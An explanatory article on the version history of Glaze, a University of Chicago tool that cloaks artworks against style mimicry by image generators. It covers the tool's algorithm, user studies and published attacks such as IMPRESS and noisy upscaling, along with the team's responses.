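# Glaze version history: how the art-protection tool was revised from the 2023 beta to version 2.2

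## How Glaze cloaks an image, and what intensity and render quality control

Glaze is a free program for artists who post their work online. It makes small changes to an image so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The SAND Lab, a computer science research group at the University of Chicago led by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, released the first beta for Windows and Mac in March 2023 and has revised the program several times since, up to version 2.2. The team keeps the source code closed because, according to its website, the Glaze Project, this makes it harder to design attacks around the program. Outsiders therefore know the method from the team's publications and from running the software, which does not always behave as the publications describe.

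### Style mimicry by fine-tuning

Style mimicry means using an image generator to produce new pictures in a particular artist's style without consent. For a famous painter, a prompt with the painter's name may be enough, because the generator has already trained on many of the works with the name attached. Most working artists have too little art in the training data for that, so a mimic takes a base model (a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download) and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a small set of the artist's images. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that describes the tool's method, reports that as few as 20 pictures can be enough and that fine-tuning took 18.3 minutes on average on a GTX 1080, a low-end consumer graphics card.

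The mimic downloads the pictures, uses a captioning model to write a short caption for each, and adds the artist's name to every caption. Inside the base model, a feature extractor turns each picture into a set of numbers called features. A generator learns to predict those features from the caption, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until it links the artist's name to the features that the artist's pictures have in common. The mimic can then put the name in any prompt and get a spaceship or a mountain range in the artist's style.

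Artists who live on commissions have to show samples of their work, so they cannot easily keep it away from mimics. In a well-known early case, a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it publicly. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people in the art community, nearly all of them full-time or freelance artists. Over 95% of the artists posted work online. Of those, 53% had already started posting less or taking work down, or expected to, and 55% of that group thought a smaller online presence would seriously hurt their careers. Glaze is meant to let artists keep posting their work.

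### The algorithm

In 2020 the lab had released Fawkes, a cloaking tool that alters photographs of faces so that facial recognition models learn the wrong face, and artists wrote to ask whether it would protect paintings, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*. When the team adapted Fawkes to art, artists rated its protection successful only 41.0% of the time. A facial recognition model's features mainly describe identity, but an image generator has to redraw the picture, so its features also describe the objects, their positions, the colours and the style. Fawkes therefore spread the small amount of visible change it was allowed across all of these.

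Glaze needs to change the style features and leave the rest unchanged, but nobody has a mathematical definition of artistic style. Shan and colleagues addressed this with style transfer, which repaints a picture in another style while keeping its subject and composition. Since the original and the repainted copy show the same content, their features differ mostly in style.

Glaze first chooses a target style. It computes the average position in feature space of the artist's works and of each candidate style, then ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist. It keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance and picks one at random. The Glaze paper used 1,119 candidates from the WikiArt collection, with labels such as "Impressionism painting by Monet", which leaves about 280 to draw from. A style close to the artist's own would make a poor target, because if Glaze pushed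 an impressionist painting towards Fauvism, the mimic's output might look much the same to an untrained eye. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze independently and corresponded with its team. Their 2024 paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, instead describes a fixed set of 50 styles ranked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The released software may well differ from the Glaze paper here.

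Next, Glaze repaints the artwork in the target style. Stable Diffusion can do this itself, given the original image and a prompt that names the style. The repainted copy serves only as a target for the last step, in which the program searches for the cloak, the change it will add to the image. It looks for the cloak δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

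- x is the original image and δ the cloak, so x + δ is the picture that the artist posts.
- T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the artwork after style transfer into T.
- Φ is the feature extractor, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two sets of features.
- LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It is 0 for identical images and rises as the difference becomes more visible.
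- p is the perturbation budget, the limit on how visible the cloak may be.
- α is a weight that sets how much an overrun of the budget counts. The paper gives no value for it.

The original paper abbreviates the visibility term to LPIPS(δ). Hönig and colleagues write it out with both images, as do Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *IMPRESS*, a study of how to remove such cloaks.

Suppose the budget p is 0.05 and two cloaks, A and B, have LPIPS values of 0.04 and 0.07. For A, 0.04 − 0.05 is negative, so the max function sets the penalty to 0 and A's score is just its feature distance. B is 0.02 over the budget, so its penalty is 0.02α. If α were 100, that penalty would be 2, and B would still have the better score if its feature distance were more than 2 below A's.

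So the budget is a soft limit, as Hönig and colleagues point out, and a finished cloak can exceed it. The penalty is also zero everywhere below the limit, whether the cloak is at 0.01 or 0.04, so the search will tend to use most of the budget if that moves the features closer to the target.

Shan and colleagues searched for the cloak using 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method that adjusts the cloak slightly at each step to lower the sum. One image took 1.2 minutes on average on a Titan RTX graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an Intel i7 processor.

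A mimic who fine-tunes a model on such images trains it to associate the artist's name with features partway to the target style. Zhao told TechCrunch at the launch that the output never fully reaches the target and is "some sort of hybrid". Shan and colleagues argue that this is enough to disrupt mimicry, because an image generator's output varies continuously and any shift in the features changes the picture. A face recogniser, by contrast, has to choose between identities, so a small shift often leaves its result unchanged. The mimic also needs a picture good enough to pass as the artist's, and a blend of two conflicting styles often is not. For the same reasons, the team expects a cloak computed on one model to have some effect on others.

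### What the two settings change

Glaze gives users two controls, intensity and render quality, which Thacker (2023) described in *Glaze protects artists' images from 'unethical AI models'* when the beta came out. Intensity sets the strength of the cloak. Higher values protect the image more but usually make the cloak more visible. Render quality sets how much computing time the program spends looking for the best result.

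Intensity corresponds to p in the formula, and render quality to the number of search steps. Raising the intensity allows a more visible cloak, and so a larger shift in features, while raising the render quality gives the program longer to find a cloak that comes close to the target within the same visibility limit. The team explains this most clearly in the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, which defines render quality as the time spent searching for the optimum "given your intensity level". Nightshade is the team's separate tool for teaching models wrong associations between words and objects. Zhao treated "perturbation strength" and "intensity" as the same thing when talking to TechCrunch about Glaze.

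The Glaze team has not published which value of p, or how many steps, each slider position stands for. Hönig and colleagues worked with version 1.1.1, where the intensity choices were Default, Medium and High. They asked for code that would let them set the parameters themselves, and the team declined. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to giving a published default, calling a budget of 0.07 the "default Glaze setup". The experiments in the original paper used 0.05. Neither number is matched to a slider position, so an artist who selects High cannot look up the protection rate that goes with it. WebGlaze, the team's invite-only web service, has no render quality setting. The Glaze Project runs every job there at medium render time and matches the default intensity to the user's style.

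The beta was slow on ordinary hardware. Thacker reported the developers' figure of around 60 minutes per image at the highest render quality on a personal laptop. That is eight times the paper's figure for a desktop-class processor. The top setting therefore probably ran well beyond 500 steps, though a slower machine would account for part of the gap. A good graphics card greatly narrowed the difference between settings. In Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*, Avram Piltch timed the June 2023 release on an RTX 3080 at 45 seconds per image on "Faster" and one minute 40 seconds on "Slowest". Version 2.0 later cut processing time again, to roughly half on some older cards, according to figures Zhao gave VentureBeat.

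Intensity is the harder setting to choose because the art that most needs a strong cloak also shows it most, a problem that several later releases tried to ease. The developers advised beta users to set intensity higher for art with smooth surfaces, such as character design and animation, because these styles are "more vulnerable to protection removal". Zhao told TechCrunch that an oil painting full of texture and colour can take a much stronger cloak before anyone notices. An architectural sketch, with clean black lines on white, has very few places for changes.

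### How much protection a larger budget buys

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge both sides of the trade-off. Their main survey had 1,156 artists, recruited through professional networks and social circles. To measure protection, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on cloaked works and showed participants four images it generated beside four originals. Participants rated Glaze's protection on a five-level scale, from "not successful at all" to "very successful". At least 10 people rated each mimicry attempt, and the protection rate is the share who answered "successful" or "very successful". The imitated artists in this part of the study were four living professionals, who had supplied unpublished work, and nine historical painters.

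To measure tolerance, the researchers showed each participant three pairs of original and cloaked images and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. They counted "willing" and "very willing" answers. In the table, a dash means the number is not in the paper.

| Perturbation budget p | Protection rated successful | Willing to post the cloaked image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cloak) | 4.6% | – |
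| 0.03 | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 32.8% |

A cloak at 0.05 provides nearly all of the measured protection. Raising the level to 0.2 adds only 2.8 percentage points and lowers the share of artists willing to post the image by about 59 points, so the team used 0.05 for the rest of its experiments. The team was still surprised that a third of artists would accept 0.2, where the cloak is plainly visible. Many of these artists said that losing their style would be worse, and over 80% already watermarked their images or posted them at reduced resolution.

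These numbers assume a mimic who has only cloaked images and trains on them unaltered. Under those conditions, hardly anyone would have reason to raise the intensity. When only a quarter of the artist's pictures in the training set were cloaked, the protection rate at p = 0.05 was 87.2%. The team also tried to remove the cloak by adding noise to the images, compressing them, and then cleaning up the mimic's output with a denoiser or an upscaler. The protection rate stayed above 85%. In 2024, a variant of the upscaling method weakened the protection far more.

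Artists counted the protection as successful when the mimic's picture was bad, as well as when it came out in another style. Either result serves the artist, but the 93.3% therefore does not measure how well Glaze hides the original style. Hönig and colleagues object that participants judged each attempt by itself, so a model that could not imitate the artist even from clean images would count in Glaze's favour. Without a cloak, however, only 4.6% of ratings counted the protection as successful (first row of the table), which answers much of this objection.

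Hönig and colleagues also found, in preliminary tests before any attempt to get round the cloak, that Glaze protected much less well than the Glaze paper had reported. They traced this to small differences in fine-tuning. Using cloaked images of one contemporary artist's work, they got visibly better imitations with a standard script from the model-sharing site Hugging Face than with the script the Glaze team had sent them. The Glaze team's script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper lists version 2.1, and it produced worse imitations even when trained on uncloaked art. The 93.3% figure therefore applies to one particular way of fine-tuning, and artists can't control which one a mimic uses.

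## From the March 2023 beta to version 1.1.1

### The beta

Ben Zhao announced the first beta on Twitter on 15 March 2023, in a post that Mezha.Media reproduced. The first painting shown publicly with a Glaze cloak was *Musa Victoriosa* by Karla Ortiz, an artist who had worked with the team and was suing several AI art companies. Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads by June, and the total had reached one million a month later, according to their conference slides.

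After cloaking an image, the beta estimated whether the cloak was strong enough and warned the user if it was not, Thacker reported. Artists had little else to rely on, since few of them could test the protection by fine-tuning a model on their own work. In the autumn the team found that this check could pass images that were still poorly protected.

In an online discussion of the release, a commenter alleged that Glaze violated the GPL, a software licence that lets people reuse code if they publish the source of the program they build with it. The commenter argued that the team would have to publish all of Glaze's source code because the program came as a single executable file. The Glaze paper's account of the release does not cover whether the allegation was right or how the team responded.

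### Spawning's test and two other attacks

Several groups tried to bypass the cloak in the first three months. Spawning, an organisation that collects artists' requests to keep their images out of AI training, made the boldest claim. Its staff reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that they had bypassed the program in less than an hour. They cloaked eight public-domain paintings by Salvador Dalí at the default settings, ran the results through a process to remove the cloak, and fine-tuned one model on the cloaked pictures and another on the cleaned ones. They then prompted both models for a "ukj style painting of a clock", using "ukj" as a made-up name for the style. They judged the second model's output to be clearly in Dalí's style.

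Dalí was a poor choice of artist for this. His paintings are so widely reproduced that Stable Diffusion had very probably learned his style already, so a hint of it would be enough for the model to reproduce it. Leaving his name out of the prompt does not prevent this, because fine-tuning ties "ukj" to whatever the eight pictures have in common, and the model can fill in the rest from its earlier training. A clock is also the subject most people associate with him. The Glaze Project now warns that Glaze is "less or not effective" for styles already trained into base models, and gives impressionism and Van Gogh as examples. Its own early survey had found hardly any difference between living and historical artists. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the artists surveyed rated the protection successful 94.3% of the time for living artists and 93.3% for historical ones.

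The comparison also lacked a baseline, because Spawning did not train a model on the unaltered paintings. Its staff thought that "even the glazed outputs communicate Dali style", so the default cloak seems to have failed on these eight works before anyone tried to remove it. Both problems make it hard to tell how much the removal added. Spawning sent its findings to the developers but did not publish the method. The Glaze paper discusses the attacks that followed the release but does not mention this test.

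Spawning's objection to the processing time held up better. Cloaking one image took 20 minutes on a MacBook with an M2 processor, and each new way of removing cloaks would force the team to change the program and artists to process all their images again. Spawning calculated that cloaking the 80 million images in its opt-out scheme would take 26.6 million hours. An artist with 200 images online would need nearly three days of computing for each new version.

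Shan and colleagues considered two other attacks the most serious so far. One used PEZ, a method for finding a text prompt that will reproduce a given picture. It needs only one image and no fine-tuning. In an attempt on Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa*, the imitation did not resemble the painting, and the team suggested that the cloak worked because it changes the picture's features directly. They published only this example and called the tests initial. They did not show what PEZ produced from the uncloaked painting, so the attack may have failed partly because of PEZ's own limitations.

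The other attack, a program called AdverseCleaner, was meant to smooth the cloak away. It repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, flattening fine noise while keeping edges sharp. This time the team ran a comparison, fine-tuning one model on original works and another on works that had gone through Glaze and then the filter. The second model still produced visibly worse imitations, though the team again gave example pictures and no success rate. Both tests are consistent with the team's earlier results for noise and compression, but they add little evidence.

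### Version 1.0

The team released version 1.0 in June 2023, mainly to make the cloak more practical. Thacker reported that the developers reworked the core algorithm to put most of its changes in areas of a picture where people are less likely to notice them, and that images looked less noisy. The algorithm also reached a result faster, according to 80 Level's *Glaze 1.0 Has Been Launched*.

The new version worked better on large areas of flat colour and on smooth gradients, which are common in comics, manga and anime. Cloaks had been most visible on such pictures. The improvement was only partial, and the Glaze Project still lists flat colours and smooth backgrounds as a limitation after version 2.0.

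Version 1.0 also offered what the developers called "limited protection" against image-to-image tools, which repaint an existing picture to match a user's prompt. This process involves no fine-tuning, so a cloak cannot rely on many training images to gradually distort how the generator represents a style. It has to disrupt the processing of a single picture, and even then the output may keep much of the original composition.

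Neither report of the release gives a measurement of this protection. Cao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests of PhotoGuard, a separate tool that cloaks photographs to stop people from editing them with a generator. They measured how closely edits of protected photographs matched edits of clean ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. PhotoGuard lowered the score to 0.41, and ordinary JPEG compression raised it to 0.52, slightly higher than their purpose-built removal method did. Glaze computes its cloaks differently, so these scores do not apply directly to Glaze, but they suggest that "limited" was a fair description.

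### WebGlaze and the end of the CLIP check

The team had designed Glaze for artists with desktop computers, but soon learned that many worked on phones, tablets or old machines without a graphics card. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free service for artists who do not use generative AI. The user uploads an image through a web form, and a server runs Glaze on it, emails the result and then deletes both copies. The service first ran on Amazon's cloud, partly on free credits, and later on a machine in the basement of the team's building, according to the Glaze Project's *WebGlaze*.

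WebGlaze 1.0 had the same kind of self-check as the beta, and the team has explained it most fully for this service. The check used CLIP, the model that matches images to text, to compute a distance score and judge from it whether a cloak was strong enough to prevent mimicry. The exact formula is not public. The Glaze paper used CLIP in a related way, sorting imitations into 40 art genres and counting the protection as a success if the artist's own genre was not among the top three guesses. On 1,000 WikiArt paintings, CLIP's top three guesses included the correct genre 96.4% of the time.

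In late September and early October 2023, the team ran many end-to-end tests, which involve cloaking art, fine-tuning a model on it, and inspecting the pictures the model generates. These tests show what a mimic would actually get. The score was a good indicator of whether the new style was present in the generated pictures, but it did not measure how much of the old style was left.

A picture can strongly show both the target style and the artist's own. For example, Glaze might push a watercolourist's work towards cubism, and the mimic's model might then paint cubist shapes in the artist's palette, with the artist's way of drawing faces. CLIP detects the cubism, so the cloak passes, although anyone who knows the artist would recognise the artist's style. The Glaze Project acknowledged that for some styles the original sometimes remained visible, which meant weaker protection than it wanted.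 A false pass like this does more harm than a false warning, which only wastes some of the artist's time, because it leads the artist to post a poorly protected picture.

In WebGlaze 1.1.0 and 1.1.1, the team replaced the score with intensities chosen for each style. The first time an artist uploads an image, WebGlaze assigns the image to a broad style category and stores that category on the artist's account. From then on, "default" means the intensity the team recommends for that category based on its end-to-end tests, and "medium" and "higher" are stronger.

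This was probably the right trade-off, but artists lost the old program's attempted assessment of each picture. The new one applies a recommended setting for a whole category and gives no warnings. The recommendation also seems to be based on the first upload, so an illustrator who starts with a textured oil painting and later uploads flat-colour cartoons would presumably get the oil painting's default for both, unless they raise the setting themselves.

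The correction weakens the CLIP figures in the Glaze paper, such as the 96.0% genre shift, but does not affect the main result, a 93.3% protection rate at the same budget, because that rate came from artists' ratings. The paper had already warned that CLIP could detect changes only at the level of genre and could not detect poor image quality. Two months later, the problem of image quality became central to a dispute over the first published method for removing Glaze cloaks.

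### IMPRESS

Bochuan Cao of Pennsylvania State University and five co-authors presented IMPRESS at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2023. Their method exploits a side effect of cloaking. When Stable Diffusion turns a clean painting into features and then back into a picture, the result is almost unchanged, but a glazed painting comes back looking different because its features describe a picture partly in the target style while its pixels still show the original.

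IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture that looks like the glazed one but survives the round trip. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x′, g) − Δ, 0)

Here g is the glazed picture, x′ is the purified one, E is the feature extractor, and D is the decoder. Δ limits how visibly x′ may differ from g. The first term is large when passing the picture through E and then D changes it. The second term has the same form as Glaze's visibility penalty, and α again sets its weight. The attacker needs only the glazed image and a base model that anyone can download, not the original painting or the target style.

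To test it, Cao and colleagues took 124 works by each artist from WikiArt, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 of them and kept the other 100 for testing. Two classifiers, one built on CLIP and the other on a diffusion model, ranked the likely genres of each imitation. An imitation counted as successful if the artist's genre was among the top three, so a higher success rate means less protection.

| Training images | CLIP classifier | Diffusion classifier |
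|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Glazed | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Glazed, then noise added | 47.9% | 40.9% |
| Glazed, then JPEG compression | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Glazed, then shrunk and enlarged | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| Glazed, then IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

IMPRESS undid about 92% of the drop that Glaze had caused on the first classifier and 75% on the second. Halving the size of the images and enlarging them again, which requires no special software, undid about half of the drop.

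The researchers also tried to build a cloak that would resist their method by adding the round-trip term to Glaze's own optimisation. At the best weight they found, the CLIP classifier still recognised 81.9% of imitations after purification. At a much higher weight, it recognised 77.1% even without purification, so the cloak hardly worked. This is roughly what one would expect, because Glaze works by making a picture's features disagree with its appearance, and the added term penalises that disagreement.

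These results do not apply directly to any release of Glaze. The Glaze team had not published its code, so the researchers rebuilt the method from the April 2023 version of the paper. Their rebuild also protected much less than the original on a similar measure. With the rebuild, 42.5% of imitations kept the artist's genre in the top three, compared with about 4% in the Glaze paper, which reported a 96.0% genre shift. The rebuilt cloaks may have been weaker than the team's, or the fine-tuning may have been better. Better fine-tuning alone weakened Glaze in the tests by Hönig and colleagues.

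### The team's reply

The IMPRESS researchers gave their code to Shan and colleagues, the Glaze team, before publication. The team ran it on images cloaked with a budget of 0.07, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 600 to 1,000 steps, and raised three objections.

The Glaze team first argued that IMPRESS had been tested on the wrong artists. The base model has already learned the styles of Monet and Van Gogh, but the people who need Glaze are mostly living artists whose styles it has barely learned. Spawning's test had the same weakness. The team tested IMPRESS on works by Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, another living artist, and found many artefacts in the imitations made after purification. It found the same with Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters of smoother pictures, and suggested that smooth surfaces are hard to restore exactly.

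The objection is sound in principle, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of sample images for four artists with no success rates. The samples compare models trained on original art with models trained on purified art, and leave out models trained on art that was glazed but never purified. They can therefore show that purification fell short of a full recovery, but not how much of the protection it removed. The point about smooth art is also in tension with the developers' warning to beta users about smooth styles.

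The second objection was that the CLIP classifier counts even a very poor cubist painting as cubist, so it scores an imitation as successful when an artist would see a failed one. The team said this was why it had stopped using CLIP distance, starting with version 1.1. The reply said that CLIP missed damage to the image, which made the attack look better than it was. The WebGlaze correction had described a different error, in which CLIP overlooked traces of the old style and so overstated Glaze's protection. Both errors are possible, and together they are a good argument against using genre scores to judge either Glaze or the attack.

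The reply does not discuss the IMPRESS paper's second classifier, which had given similar results. That classifier also predicted genres, so it probably failed to detect poor quality too. Shan and colleagues wanted human judges instead, but noted that ordinary online survey workers often lack the expertise and that professional artists can be too expensive. They did not run a survey of human judges for the reply.

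Their last objection was that IMPRESS harms clean images. When they ran it on original artworks, the results were much blurrier and had lost texture. This matters if a mimic cannot tell which pictures are cloaked and has to purify them all. In the Glaze paper's test of a detector, fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked, and it found fewer than 53% of the cloaked pictures. IMPRESS may offer a better detector, however, because the way a glazed picture changes when encoded and decoded reveals the cloak.

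The Glaze Project did not present any release as an answer to IMPRESS. It lists IMPRESS as one of two known attacks and links to its own written comments, but it describes a change to the program only for the other, the noisy upscaling attack of June 2024. Version 1.1 came out before the NeurIPS conference and may have overlapped with the private discussions, but the team said it made that release because the CLIP score had failed.

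### Two dates for version 1.1.1

Sources give different dates for version 1.1.1. The team's account of WebGlaze places both 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 in early October without naming a year, and the team's reply to IMPRESS dates version 1.1 to October 2023. Softpedia, a software download site, lists 1.1.1 under 10 February 2024 in its *Glaze Changelog* (2024) and describes it as a patch for a bug that gave images "significantly more artifacts" in version 1.1.

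The two dates probably belong to different products. WebGlaze reached 1.1.1 in October 2023, when the team was replacing the CLIP score, and the desktop program got its own 1.1.1 later, to fix the artefacts. The descriptions of the two updates support this, since neither mentions the other's change. The February date is less certain than the October one. Softpedia also lists changes from April 2024 under 1.1.1, including better protection against SDXL, but those changes belong to version 2.0. Its dates may record when the site updated its listing, so the desktop patch could be somewhat older than 10 February.

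Artists who cloaked pictures with the faulty desktop version got more visible damage than their chosen intensity should have produced, and had to process those pictures again to remove it.

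## Glaze 2.0, the noisy upscaling attack and version 2.1

### Why a new base model can weaken a cloak

Shan and colleagues ran most of their 2023 tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. SDXL, a larger open model, came out later that year, and mimics could already use it while the team was repairing version 1.1. A cloak that works on one base model can be weaker on another.

This happens because Glaze uses one particular feature extractor to measure the cloak's effect as it searches for a cloak. A mimic whose model has a different extractor gets different features from the same pixels, and the cloak may shift them less or in another direction. The cloak then protects the artist only to the extent that it transfers, meaning that it also shifts the features in extractors not used in the search. Extractors often learn similar patterns, so some transfer is likely, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

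Shan and colleagues tested transfer with three extractors. The mimic always fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with extractor A, while the artist computed the cloak on B or C. B had a different design from A but the same training data, a large photograph collection called ImageNet. C also had a different design and was trained on celebrity portraits instead. Artists rated the protection successful more than 90.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% or more when both sides used the same extractor. Protection was slightly weaker with C than with B. The team also uploaded glazed art to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images without disclosing which model it uses. The protection rate there was above 92.1%.

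Cloaks transferred well between models in 2023, at least when the mimic trained on them unaltered. Hönig and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, the part that Glaze targets, so a cloak does not need to transfer between them. The developers of SDXL trained a new encoder for it, so a cloak made for the older models had to transfer to SDXL. The Glaze team did not publish a figure for how much protection its version 1 cloaks lost on SDXL.

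### The April 2024 release

Version 2.0 came out in mid-April 2024. In release notes that Softpedia reproduced, the team claimed "significantly improved robustness" against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons. It also claimed to have made the cloak less noticeable and dealt with "non-convergent patch artifacts", presumably blotches in areas where the search had not settled on a good solution.

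The new version ran about 50% faster on most computers. It ran more than five times faster on Macs with M1 to M3 chips because it could now use their built-in graphics processors, according to 80 Level's *Artists' Protection Against AI Glaze Gets More Effective With New Version*. An illustrator quoted in CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* processed an image in under two minutes on an old graphics card and found the artefacts much less aggressive. The extra speed partly addressed Spawning's complaint about the beta.

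Zhao told VentureBeat that Glaze concentrates on Stable Diffusion because it is "by far the primary way that people mimic artists". Anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, whereas DALL-E 3, Firefly and Gemini offered no easy way to copy an individual artist. Zhao also said the team would stop offering Glaze 1, since version 2 was a "drop-in replacement" and should be better in every way. When version 2 came out, CG Channel noted that the edition for Intel Macs was still at 1.1.1.

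The team has not published the changes to the algorithm. The Glaze Project lists only one paper on Glaze, from 2023, and the release notes include speeds but no protection rates. Outsiders cannot tell whether version 2.0 computes its cloaks on SDXL's encoder, on several encoders at once, or on the old one with some other improvement. Zhao told VentureBeat that the new version causes "more disruptive artifacts" in a mimic's pictures, which suggests that the team judged the improvement by how badly the imitations came out.

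### Restoring the training images

Two months later, Hönig and colleagues, three researchers at ETH Zurich and one at Google DeepMind, published four attacks on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They deliberately used methods that need little skill. Three of the attacks only process the protected images before training, so they would work even with a closed model, if its owner lets customers fine-tune it.

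- **Gaussian noising** adds a small amount of random noise to the image.
- **DiffPure** adds noise and then uses an image generator, in this case SDXL, to remove it.
- **Noisy upscaling** adds noise and then runs the image through a diffusion upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
- **IMPRESS++** extends the purification method of Cao and colleagues and also cleans up the generated pictures. It is the most complicated of the four.

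Noisy upscaling worked best, although noise alone only covers the cloak and upscaling alone roughly preserves it. The upscaler's developers had trained it on noisy pictures, so it removes noise as it rebuilds an image. When the mimic adds noise first, the upscaler replaces much of the fine detail with its own prediction, which removes most of the cloak.

Shan and colleagues had tested much the same steps in 2023. The protection rate stayed above 87.4% when they added noise to the cloaked artworks or compressed them, and above 85.3% when they ran the model's output through a denoiser or a diffusion upscaler.

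In that test, the restoration came after the model had already trained on damaged pictures, which made its output noisy. A denoiser can clean up the surface of that output, but the model has already learned the shift in style, and the team still found artefacts around faces and other complex areas. The artists counted poor pictures as successful protection, so the damage the mimic had added improved Glaze's results. Noisy upscaling instead restores the artworks before fine-tuning, so the model trains on clean-looking pictures.

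Hönig and colleagues describe their method as the 2023 one with noise in place of JPEG compression, but they also changed the order of the steps, restoring the images before training. The attack needed both changes. The upscaler could repair the damage from noise, but when they compressed a protected picture instead, it magnified the compression artefacts.

### The user study

For the main experiment, Hönig and colleagues used Glaze 1.1.1 with intensity set to High and render quality set to Slowest. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 images by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Two of the contemporary artists had also appeared in the Glaze paper. Each fine-tuned model generated pictures for the same ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a castle in the jungle".

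Raters saw pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. They chose the one with the higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. Five people judged each pair. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art, so 50% means protection made no difference and a rate near zero means it worked very well. The comparison with unprotected art also addresses the researchers' own objection to the Glaze study.

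The results for Glaze, averaged over the ten artists, were:

| What the mimic did to the glazed images | Success on quality | Success on style |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Gaussian noising | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of the four for each prompt | 56.6% | 51.2% |

Glaze already does badly in the first row. In the 2023 study, imitations of unprotected art failed about 4% of the time and imitations of glazed art succeeded about 6% of the time. A rater should prefer the picture from glazed art only in one of those two cases, so Hönig and colleagues calculate that raters should have preferred it at most 10% of the time. Careless voting may explain part of the excess, since random choices push every result towards 50%. But when the mimic did nothing to counter the protection, the same pool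 of raters preferred the picture from Mist-protected art on quality only 9.0% of the time, so they could evidently recognise a spoiled picture.

Averaged over the two questions, noisy upscaling raised the success rate against Glaze from 26.5% to 40.5%, which closes about 60% of the gap to 50%. Glaze was the weakest of the three tools before any countermeasure and, by a small margin, the strongest after this one. The last row of the table somewhat overstates the mimic's success because it compares the best of four attempts, as chosen by the raters' votes, with a single attempt from clean art. It does not show that glazed art makes better training material than clean art. But a real mimic can also try several methods and keep the best picture, which is the situation the researchers wanted to represent.

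The researchers also used the study to answer an argument from the IMPRESS dispute, that purification works mainly on famous artists whom the base model already knows. Across all three tools, noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. For Glaze alone, the artist-by-artist results average 43.0% for historical artists and 38.0% for contemporary ones, a difference in the direction the Glaze team had predicted. One contemporary artist, at 21%, accounts for nearly all of that difference, and the other four average about 42%. The researchers noted that their model imitated this artist poorly even from unprotected images. Five artists in each group are too few to settle the question, but the results offer little support for the idea that living artists are generally safer.

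The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. After their answers in a pilot study were barely better than random, the researchers added quality checks. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose the weaknesses of a protective tool. The researchers argue that lay opinion matters because most people who might buy an imitation are not artists. That is a fair point about lost sales, but an artist may care just as much about a resemblance that only colleagues would notice.

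### A small test of version 2.0

Version 2.0 came out after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study, and they did not repeat it. Instead, they ran a much smaller test on the work of one artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style and posts as @nulevoy. The Glaze team had claimed the greatest improvement for smooth cartoon art. At the highest protection setting, version 2.0 left more visible changes than 1.1.1, spread evenly over the picture. Noisy upscaling still removed them, and the researchers judged the resulting imitations almost perfect.

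The evidence is a set of sample pictures, with no success rate. Voloshin was the first contemporary artist the researchers had experimented with, so the attack may work unusually well on this style. Their usual set-up fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the appendix does not mention mimicry with SDXL, which the release claim also covered. Still, it is hard to dismiss one clear failure on the kind of art that version 2.0 was meant to help.

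The finding on visibility contradicts both the release notes and the illustrator's first impression. The comparisons may not be equivalent, though, because the top setting in 2.0 could allow a stronger cloak than High did in 1.1.1.

### Version 2.1

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the Glaze team before publication. In a written reply, the team confirmed much of the result. It found that its own version of noisy upscaling had a "significant impact" on version 1's protection and "some impact" on version 2.0's. After the researchers shared their code, the team acknowledged that the shared code produced better images than its own version.

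The team's main reservation was that the attack damages the artwork. It compared noisy upscaling to firing a shotgun at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill in the holes. This replaces the artist's own pixels along with the cloak, so a mimic who removes more of the cloak has less of the original style left to learn from. The team found the damage worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The attack does little damage to smooth pictures with clear colours and works best on them, especially in styles that base models already reproduce well, such as anime.

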